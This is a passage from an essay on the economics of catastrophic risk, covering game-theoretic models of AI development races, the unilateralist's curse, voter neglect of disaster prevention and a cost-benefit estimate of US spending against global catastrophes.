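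A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of being first, and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20 per cent. The gain is then 24. The table shows one country's average payoff.

| Cost of catastrophe (*c*) | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
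| 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When the cost is 40, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, so the game is a stag hunt.

But even with the larger loss, both countries accelerating is still an equilibrium. A country whose rival is accelerating suffers the loss, *c*, anyway, so by holding back it would give up 24 and avoid none of that loss. A country that doesn't know what its rival will do should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 24/*c*, which is 60 per cent here. A worse disaster reduces the amount of trust the countries need, so if the loss were 240, a 10 per cent chance would be enough.

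The two countries also need to agree about the danger, and Abraham and colleagues assume that they do. If one country put the cost at 10 and the other at 40, the country with the lower estimate would accelerate whatever the other did, and the other would follow.

In this model, the two countries together do best at the baseline speed for any positive cost, because whatever one gains by being first, the other loses. They are still certain to race if the cost is small, and if it is large, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

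Countries can also change their speed during the race. Suppose each round of development has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, nothing else is at stake in the meantime, and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. A country that cheats then benefits only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, which reduces its expected gain from 24 to 2.4. Any loss above 2.4 would deter it. However, the threat works only if countries can see each other accelerate, and profits from faster progress before AGI would make cheating more tempting.

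A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar argument about whether to build superintelligence at all. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains *W* and the other loses *W*. With probability *q* the winner loses control, and both sides lose *D*. Building while the other side refrains is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is more than *qD*, so a joint pause becomes an equilibrium once

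*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The dividing line is a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to a post by Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. On the essay's assumptions, the line would be at 50 per cent only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

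The dividing line does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody can lose to a rival that isn't building. But the fear of losing raises the amount of trust each side needs to pause. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62 per cent.

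The essay's weakest assumption is that nothing is lost if nobody builds superintelligence. One reader objected that superintelligence could let an individual decision-maker live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Suppose safe AI would also give each side medical benefits worth twice as much as winning, whoever built it. With doom still nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides would prefer racing to a joint pause if the chance of doom was below 18 per cent. Between 18 and 25 per cent they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 25 per cent in a stag hunt.

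These ratios also depend on who is deciding. According to an essay in Time, whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it might matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. A chief executive could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma at a level of danger that would put two governments in a stag hunt.

Other authors disagree about which game describes the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the contest for superintelligence a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their account, the case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that adding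 existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary paper written with the help of AI, argues that racing is the better choice whatever rivals do and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The monitoring claim does more to weaken the case for cooperation, because countries in a stag hunt also need to know what their rivals are doing.

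### A loss that cancels out

Tan, whose model of two rival developers came up earlier, objects that this reasoning applies only before a race begins. Once it is under way, he argues, a developer should assume that its rival will deploy if it does not, so its choice is between deploying first and deploying second.

Suppose the technology is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and works safely with probability *π*. If it fails, each developer loses *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

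- *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for the developer that goes first
- −(1 − *π*)*D* for the other

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. The table compares this threshold with the two more cautious ones described earlier, for *I* = 1, *π* = 0.9 and two values of *D*.

| Who decides | Lowest prize that justifies deployment | If *D* is 100 | If *D* is 1,000 |
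|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that expects its rival to deploy otherwise | *I*/*π* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A developer with no rival, counting its own loss (private threshold) | [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π* | 12.2 | 112.2 |
| A planner who counts both developers' losses (social threshold) | [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π* | 23.3 | 223.3 |

Tan calls the range between the trigger and the private threshold the "suicide region". For example, if *D* is 100 and the prize is worth 5, the expected value is −6.5 for going first and −10 for going second. Each developer would rather go first, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. Making the disaster ten times as bad makes this region much wider but doesn't change when anyone deploys.

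The loss cancels exactly only if each developer thinks its rival's system is as safe as its own. If one thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of working safely and its rival's only 85 per cent, it believes that going first lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. With *D* at 100, this is worth 5 to it, more than the cost of deploying, so it would prefer to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. If both developers think this way, both have more reason to go first the worse the disaster would be.

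Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such a warning could turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by raising both countries' estimates of the harm.

Tan's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the rival will deploy. In the example with a prize of 5, a developer that expects its rival to wait should also wait, because waiting yields 0 and deploying yields −6.5. His payoffs therefore also describe a stag hunt throughout the suicide region, but his assumption leaves out the good equilibrium, in which both developers wait.

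However, there is a reason to expect early deployment. Suppose each developer expects the other to deploy as soon as the prize passes 12.2, when deployment becomes worthwhile in its own right. Each would then rather deploy slightly earlier than come second. Its rival, anticipating this, would deploy earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until the prize at deployment is worth only 1.1.

This unravelling starts only if the prize will eventually be large enough for a developer with no rival to justify deploying. If *D* were 1,000 and neither developer expected the prize ever to reach 112, neither would have a reason to deploy first, so both could safely wait. A bad enough disaster can therefore restrain the developers even with Tan's payoffs, if each trusts the other to understand the danger.

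### Tan's remedies

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to charge a developer for deploying an unsafe system, in addition to the loss it would suffer anyway. This charge does not cancel, because the developer's rival would not pay it. If the charge is *M*, the trigger becomes [*I* + (1 − *π*)*M*]/*π*, which equals the social threshold when *M* is 2*D*, or 200 in the example.

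Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that a smaller deposit would still help. Developers would pay it before deployment and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Unlike ordinary liability, this could deter a developer from risking extinction, because nobody would have to collect damages afterward.

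A penalty of this kind could be much smaller than 2*D*. The formula assumes that a developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in ten. If a developer were certain to lose its deposit for skipping certification, a deposit of 20 would deter it as strongly as a one-in-ten chance of losing 200. The scheme would then depend on how well the certifier could judge safety.

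The second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives a share *S*, the trigger is *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*]. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize only raises the trigger from 1.1 to 2.2, and reaching the social threshold of 23.3 would take a share of about 48 per cent. Rivals would also have to believe the promise to share, and a winner with decisive power over everyone else might not keep it.

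### Racing and pacing

Tan's developers can't respond to each other after one of them deploys. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies that year's calls for pacing AI, instead models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

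When a firm develops at full speed, its own progress makes its profit grow at a rate *α*, and a rival at full speed reduces that growth by *β*, which is smaller than *α*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, meaning they advance along the safety threshold, each firm's profit grows at *g*(*α* − *β*) without any risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to each firm's profit growth, and both firms prefer to pace only if the hazard from racing is greater than this.

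A leading firm faces a different calculation if its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader would give up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth, because its rival's progress would still hurt it just as much. In return, it would avoid the hazard until its rival caught up. If the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm that found itself ahead would do better to slow down for a while, so the all-out race is no longer an equilibrium.

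The hazard may rise as firms get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold equally attractive. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, or 5 and 10 per cent a year if the unit of time is a decade. The table shows each firm's value in years of its initial profit, using the discount rate from one of their examples, which is 30 per cent a year on this scale.

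| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing; permanent pacing cannot last |
| 7.5% | 3.6 | 4.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing; the all-out race is no longer an equilibrium |

Greater danger slows the race here, but over a wide middle range of danger it makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. In that range, a firm can't bring about restraint by slowing down alone. If its rival always races, the firm gets a brief period of safety and loses its lead.

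In pacing, the leader first slows or pauses until the other firm catches up, and then both advance in step with the safety threshold. But if safety has fallen too far behind, the leader races on, because waiting for it to catch up would sacrifice too much growth while the existing systems stayed dangerous. Firms that agree in principle about pacing may therefore wait too long to start.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the hazard above the threshold is constant, the cut-offs fall to 2 and 4 per cent a year. The firms then give up less growth by waiting for safety, so a smaller danger is enough to restrain them.

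### Who bears the harm

In the middle range of hazards, the firms harm each other by racing. At a hazard of 7.5 per cent a year, each firm is worth about 9 per cent less if they race than if they pace. Each therefore has a selfish reason to want an agreement to pace, and because pacing carries no risk in this model, the agreement would also protect outsiders.

When the danger is below the lower cut-off, both firms prefer to race, so an agreement between them would not stop the race. Yet the danger is low only compared with the profits from speed. At 3 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within a decade is about one in four. Disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so the harm falls on people outside the firms, whom the model leaves out.

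Even fairly small harm to outsiders can make pacing better than racing overall. Suppose each firm starts with a profit of $10 billion a year. At a hazard of 3 per cent, racing is worth about $7 billion more than pacing to the two firms together. A planner who used the same discount rate but also counted outsiders would prefer pacing if a disaster would cost outsiders more than about $77 billion. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected loss to outsiders would be about 130 times the firms' gain. These figures leave out any gains to outsiders from faster progress, which could be large.

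Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace their development if they took into account some of society's losses. A charge on dangerous development could have this effect. Agreements between competitors work better in the middle range, while outside pressure is needed in the low range, even if the firms trust each other completely.

### Hidden progress

AI firms often have more capable systems in-house than they have released, so rivals may not see their progress right away. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an agreement can then race unnoticed during the delay and build a lead. Its rival can start racing too once it finds out, but can't undo the lead.

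Pacing can't be sustained at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can be sustained however long the delay is if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the two, the longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the hazard. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard, it is between ten and eleven months at a hazard of 6 per cent a year, about two years and eight months at 7.5 per cent, and about six years at 9 per cent. Pacing can withstand longer secrecy when the race is more dangerous, because a cheat has less to gain from starting it.

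Firms may therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems. They may understate the case for openness, because they assume that a system creates no danger until the firm releases it. If unreleased systems can cause disasters, outsiders have another reason to want to know about them.

### Why the models disagree

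The results differ partly because the models make a disaster worse in different ways. Tan increases the loss while keeping its probability fixed, whereas Fudenberg and Koh increase the probability and always set the loss equal to the firms' future profits. But the results would still differ if both models increased the loss, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms with more to lose would be more willing to pace.

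The models differ more importantly in whether one competitor can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model, when a developer waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger falls as soon as the leading firm slows down, and its rival may choose to stop at the safety threshold after catching up. Tan's cancellation can also occur in their model when two firms are level and one is certain to race. The other can't reduce the danger by slowing, so it might as well race.

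The cancellation depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, in an author's comment, that restraint becomes much more attractive if the loser's system could cause one as well. Suppose each side's system would have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the rival builds, joining in raises the total chance of doom from 20 to 36 per cent. On the essay's payoffs, a side then does better to accept defeat than to build. With these values, restraint is the best choice against a reckless rival whenever each system's chance of causing doom is above about 11 per cent.

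The size of the prize for being first matters too. In Tan's model, the loser normally gets nothing and the winner's advantage is permanent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business and can catch up if its rival slows down. Their model seems closer to a market in which developers keep releasing improved systems. Tan's would fit better if one system could give its owner lasting control over everyone else.

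A race could also change from one kind to the other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm developers while their rivals are far from being able to deploy AGI, because a leader that knows it has time can be careful. Near the end of the race, monitoring could cause a rush, because a developer that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

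### Waiting for others to go first

Competitors may also have a reason to delay if they can learn by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh cite a dynamic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) of a race to implement a risky technology, in which waiting allows further learning. Choi and colleagues compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits. Competing firms may deploy too early because the first gains an advantage, or wait too long because each hopes another will experiment. They can deploy too early even if the timing that maximises joint profits is also best for society.

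Suppose a working product is worth 10 to each of two firms, but the first version has a 10 per cent chance of failing and costing its maker 20. The firm that goes first gets 7 on average. If the second firm can learn from any failure and avoid repeating it, it gets 10, so each firm wants the other to go first. This is a version of Chicken, and both may wait longer than is good for them. But if a failure would cost both firms 20, the second firm also gets 7 on average and gains nothing by letting its rival take the risk. Learning from a rival's mistakes therefore encourages caution only when the second firm expects to survive them.

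## Error, politics and other causes of excessive risk

In most of the models so far, people judge the danger correctly and excessive risk comes from their incentives. But a society can run too much risk even if nobody passes any harm on to others. Decision-makers may misjudge the danger, or voters may pay no attention to it. People may also be willing to knowingly accept some risks that look excessive. The cause matters because a treaty that stops countries from free riding does nothing about a danger they all underestimate.

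### When the most optimistic person decides

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it is usually the one with the highest opinion of it, and that opinion is probably too high.

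In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of a step to everyone, with some random error, and act if the estimate is positive. If a harmful step has a probability *p* of looking good to any one of them, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five people each err 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 41 per cent. With twenty people, it is 88 per cent. Nobody in the model is biased, since the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But one optimistic error is enough to cause the harm, however pessimistic the others are.

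Altruism doesn't reduce the risk here. It did in the ten-country example because it made each country count the others' losses, but the people in this model already count everyone's losses in full. If a scientist wrongly believes that publishing a dangerous result will save lives, caring more about others gives him more reason to publish it.

A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item worth that price (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues 2024) gives an example from biology. One team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse. The synthesis took about six months and cost about $100,000, according to Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture.

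The curse depends on people making independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same flawed study, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful step is 10 per cent however many people there are.

### Remedies for the curse

People can share their evidence before anyone acts. But some evidence is itself dangerous to share, and well-informed people may still disagree.

They can also correct for the curse in their own reasoning. Suppose a step is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and each of five people independently judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks it helpful can be 90 per cent sure from his own judgment alone. But his choice matters only if the other four hold back. If they do so because they all judged the step harmful, the chance that it is helpful is only 1 in 730.

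Simply acting on one's own judgement is therefore not an equilibrium, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational people largely escape the problem. If the possible harm and benefit are equally large, the five would do best to act on a favourable judgement only about half the time. This lowers the chance that somebody takes a harmful step, but only to 23 per cent.

The third remedy is to let a group or a chosen person decide, and to follow the decision even if it seems wrong. The table compares these rules for the same five people.

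| Who decides | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a helpful step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own judgement | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Anyone, but acting on a favourable judgement only half the time | 23% | 95% |
| One person chosen in advance | 10% | 90% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Everyone, with a veto for each | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote works well because one person's error rarely changes the result, but the people involved have to know about each other and respect the outcome. American microbiologists coordinated in a similar way in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. National laws can't always achieve this kind of coordination, because a country that favors a risky step may allow it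 when others don't.

The curse also works in reverse, as the last row suggests. If a worthwhile safety treaty needs the approval of all five countries, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one country blocks it is 41 per cent.

The main objection is that deferring to others also blocks good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede more conformity might not have improved history. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also suggest that past societies had other, stronger pressures to conform, which have weakened in modern science because it rewards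 originality.

The objection is more persuasive for leaks and unpopular ideas than for steps that could kill millions. If a harmful step did a hundred times as much damage as a helpful one did good, and people judged steps as before, even a majority vote would be only slightly better than banning all such steps, and the veto would become the best rule in the table.

### Misjudging the danger

A single government with no rivals can also misjudge the danger. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh notes that estimates of extinction risk rest on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement, so they may be too low. They may also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. A century ago, nobody was worried about nuclear weapons or bioterrorism.

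Sparse evidence can also make people too fearful. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and people judge the risk by the past fifty years. About 61 per cent of the time, they will have seen no disaster and will think there is no risk. Otherwise they will have seen at least one and will put the risk at 2 per cent a year or more. Their estimates are right on average, but at any given time most such societies underestimate the risk. People cannot overestimate the risk of their own extinction in this way, because no one would survive to count it in the record.

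People may also ignore small chances altogether. Leigh mentions that many rich countries lacked protective equipment and tests when Covid-19 arrived, even though SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks had shown how quickly new diseases could spread. Misjudgement and domestic politics are more plausible explanations for this than free riding between countries, because masks and tests mainly protect the country that buys them.

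Those who profit from a dangerous activity have a further reason to underestimate the danger, since believing the activity is safe lets them carry on with a clear conscience. Even without self-deception, people who think a technology is safe are more likely to go into building it, so people in an industry may sincerely be more optimistic about its safety than the public. This kind of error is partly a result of externalities, because an owner who would bear all the harm from a mistake would have more reason to check the facts.

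Error can produce the same outcome as free riding. Suppose the ten countries in the earlier example merged under one government, ending the free riding, but that government thought the initial risk was 0.2 per cent when it was really 2 per cent. It would spend $693 billion and leave a real risk of 0.5 per cent, the same as ten well-informed countries acting separately. The two problems also compound, because if ten separate countries all made this mistake, none would spend anything and the risk would stay at 2 per cent.

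### Why voters don't study remote dangers

Suppose an American voter could learn enough about a danger to recognise a better policy, which would be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million people. Studying the danger would take ten hours of her time, worth $300, and her vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election. Her own expected gain from studying is a hundredth of a cent, but the expected gain to the whole country is $34,000. She will sensibly spend the ten hours on something else, a choice economists call rational ignorance.

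This is free riding within a country, because a well-informed electorate is a public good. If everyone studied and the better policy won, each voter would be $700 better off, so an agreement that made everyone study would benefit them all.

People can also take excessive risks by mistake, even when no one else is involved. Someone living alone beside a volcano has a strong reason to study it, because his survival depends on his own choice, but he may still misread the signs. An agreement with other people would not correct his mistake unless they knew something he didn't.

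Politicians also gain little from prevention, as Leigh pointed out, because its successes are invisible. Officials are much more visible when they hand out cheques after a flood.

### How Americans vote on disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared federal disaster spending in the three years before each election with the vote for the president's party. They adjusted for disaster damage, the previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

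An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, and it took about $27,000 of relief to gain one vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in total. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the total runs from $3 to $27, but even the low figure is well above the dollar spent. An extra dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, because governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first.

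Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for shared relief such as clearing debris. This suggests that voters reward what they personally receive. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared projects, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would reward it if it came as private payments.

They found little sign that voters were simply confused about which president to credit. Even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes. Larger projects did no better than smaller ones.

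*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) presents the main challenge to their conclusion, using surveys that asked Americans directly what they wanted. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 people, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Extra spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much additional support as extra spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, after Covid-19 had faded from the news, again found a strong preference for prevention.

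Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. The sample is small, and politicians may have held some of these votes just after a disaster, when people were paying attention. But the results give some reason to think that people meant what they said in the survey.

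Both studies could be right. The survey told people what each governor had spent, but Gilens and colleagues note that real voters seldom find out. Rational ignorance would explain why people support prevention when asked about it but don't reward it at the polls. Healy and Malhotra's result on large projects counts somewhat against this explanation, since voters should notice large projects more easily, but the researchers had no measure of news coverage.

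Other evidence suggests that attention matters. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local leaders and businesses. Healy and Malhotra report that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in those counties than elsewhere in 2000, relative to 1996, although other differences between the counties could explain the gap. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study, which concluded that people opposed preparedness because of missing information and misconceptions, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters.

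Politicians may misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. But legislators typically think voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If this belief is why they neglect prevention, better polling might help.

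### Risks that people really want

Sometimes people understand a danger and accept it because they want what comes with it, in which case society isn't running more risk than its members want. Jones's and Bostrom's planners accept considerable danger in return for higher incomes or longer lives, and real people may do the same.

If well-informed people really want the benefits of a risk, they should still choose it in a binding vote. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, groups preserved the shared pool when a vote bound everyone, so a desire to take more can't explain why the pools ran out without a vote. This test works only if the people who bear the risk can also vote. If only those who profit vote, their approval may just reflect an externality.

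### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what should happen to risk under each explanation if only one condition changes. "Better information" means more accurate knowledge of the danger, and the merger combines all the decision-makers into one.

| Cause of the risk | Better information | Merger | More liability for harm to others | Officials serve longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding between countries or firms | No consistent change | Falls | Falls, as far as they can pay | Little change |
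| Unilateralist's curse | Falls | Falls | No change if they are pure altruists | Little change |
| Underestimated danger | Falls | Little change if all make the same error | Little change | Little change |
| Voter ignorance and invisible prevention | Falls if voters take it in | Little change, or rises | Falls if officials themselves must pay | May fall a little |
| A real taste for the benefits | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

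The effect of information on free riding depends on what people learn. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game did much better when they knew exactly where the threshold was, but knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

Liability doesn't deter a pure altruist who thinks a step is beneficial, because a payment from him to the victims leaves the total harm unchanged. Most people mind losing their own money, so in practice liability would probably stop some harmful steps, along with some helpful ones. Liability also does little to deter someone who wrongly thinks an accident is very unlikely, because he doesn't expect to pay.

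Merging countries can worsen voter ignorance, because each vote counts for less in a larger electorate. A world government could therefore end free riding between countries while giving its citizens even less reason to study the dangers it managed.

Longer terms of office are a weak test for rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance is about 0.4 per cent over a four-year term and 0.8 per cent over an eight-year one. Either way, the official will almost certainly have left office before it happens. The test would be more useful for floods, which are common enough that an official may still be in office when a new flood wall holds back the water.

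In principle, the best way to separate the causes is therefore to compare how risk changes when people get new information and when they merge. If risk falls when people learn the true odds but not when they merge, they had probably misjudged it. If it falls only when they merge, free riding is more likely. Risk caused by the unilateralist's curse should fall in both cases, but so should risk caused by a mixture of free riding and error. To tell these apart, one would need to know who took the dangerous step. Under the curse it would probably be the person with the most optimistic estimate, and under an externality the one with the most to gain. These may be the same person if profit makes people optimistic.

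Another approach is to ask people whether they would accept a rule that required everyone to take more precautions. Free riders who understand the danger should say yes. People who underestimate the danger should say no, and so should people who really want the benefits. Asking people to estimate the danger could tell these two groups apart. But people may not answer honestly if they expect their answers to affect policy.

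Laboratory experiments can hold some of these causes fixed. Barrett and Dannenberg told their players the odds, so misjudged odds can't easily explain why groups with an uncertain threshold failed. Their results show that free riding can produce too much risk by itself, but not how much of the real-world risk it causes.

Outside the laboratory, several conditions usually change at once. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, and Congress paid for more levees. The hurricane had shown people the danger, held their attention, and given politicians reason to fear blame. Researchers can't tell from the extra spending alone which of these mattered most.

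The record of past catastrophes helps even less, because there have been so few. A society that runs a 0.05 per cent risk of catastrophe each year has about a 98 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without one. At ten times that risk, it would still have a 78 per cent chance, so fifty quiet years are almost no evidence that a society has been careful.

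## Measured gaps in public spending and carbon prices

The test for whether one country should pay for asteroid defence alone also helps to distinguish free riding between countries from other causes of excessive risk. If a country doesn't take a precaution that is worth the full cost to its own people, the cause is probably domestic. If the precaution is worth the cost only when benefits to other countries are counted, free riding is a more likely explanation.

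### What prevention is worth to Americans alone

Shulman and Thornley apply this test to the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Ord's estimates of a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade at a constant rate. Since there are fewer than 9 billion people, each person would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. After allowing for Americans who will die of something else first, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade,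 roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They put the cost of a ten-year programme to reduce these risks at $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About $176 billion would pay for biological defences that the Biden administration requested in its 2023 budget, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. Another $122 billion would pay for a network to look for new pathogens in American waterways and wastewater. Nuclear measures and AI safety would get up to $10 billion each.

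Shulman and Thornley claim that the programme would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out what that is worth to Americans as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points (5/9 of 0.1).
- Among 330 million people, this saves at least 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
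- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme therefore passes the test. About 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, so it is worth about $517 billion to them alone. It passes even without counting the benefits to foreigners or future generations.

Most of these assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut in risk, and the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million. The table shows how much the answer changes with the assumptions. Its first row halves Shulman and Thornley's lowest estimate of the cut, a case they don't consider.

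| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Value to Americans | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | $0.81 |
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

### How firm the result is

The weakest step is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they have no model or data to show that the programme clears it. On their cautious figures, the programme would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points. Jones's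 estimates of the best level of spending on AI safety have the same weakness.

A cut of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the total risk, but a much larger share of the risk that most of the money would address. About 94 per cent of the money would go to biological defences, and a 3 per cent risk from engineered pandemics over a century is only about 0.3 per cent over a decade. If the biological measures had to produce the whole reduction, they would have to remove a third of that risk. (Ord's 3 per cent leaves out pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity eventually recovers, so the true fraction would be smaller.) The $20 billion for nuclear weapons and AI would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.003 points, so the case for those cheaper measures is much stronger than the case for the programme as a whole.

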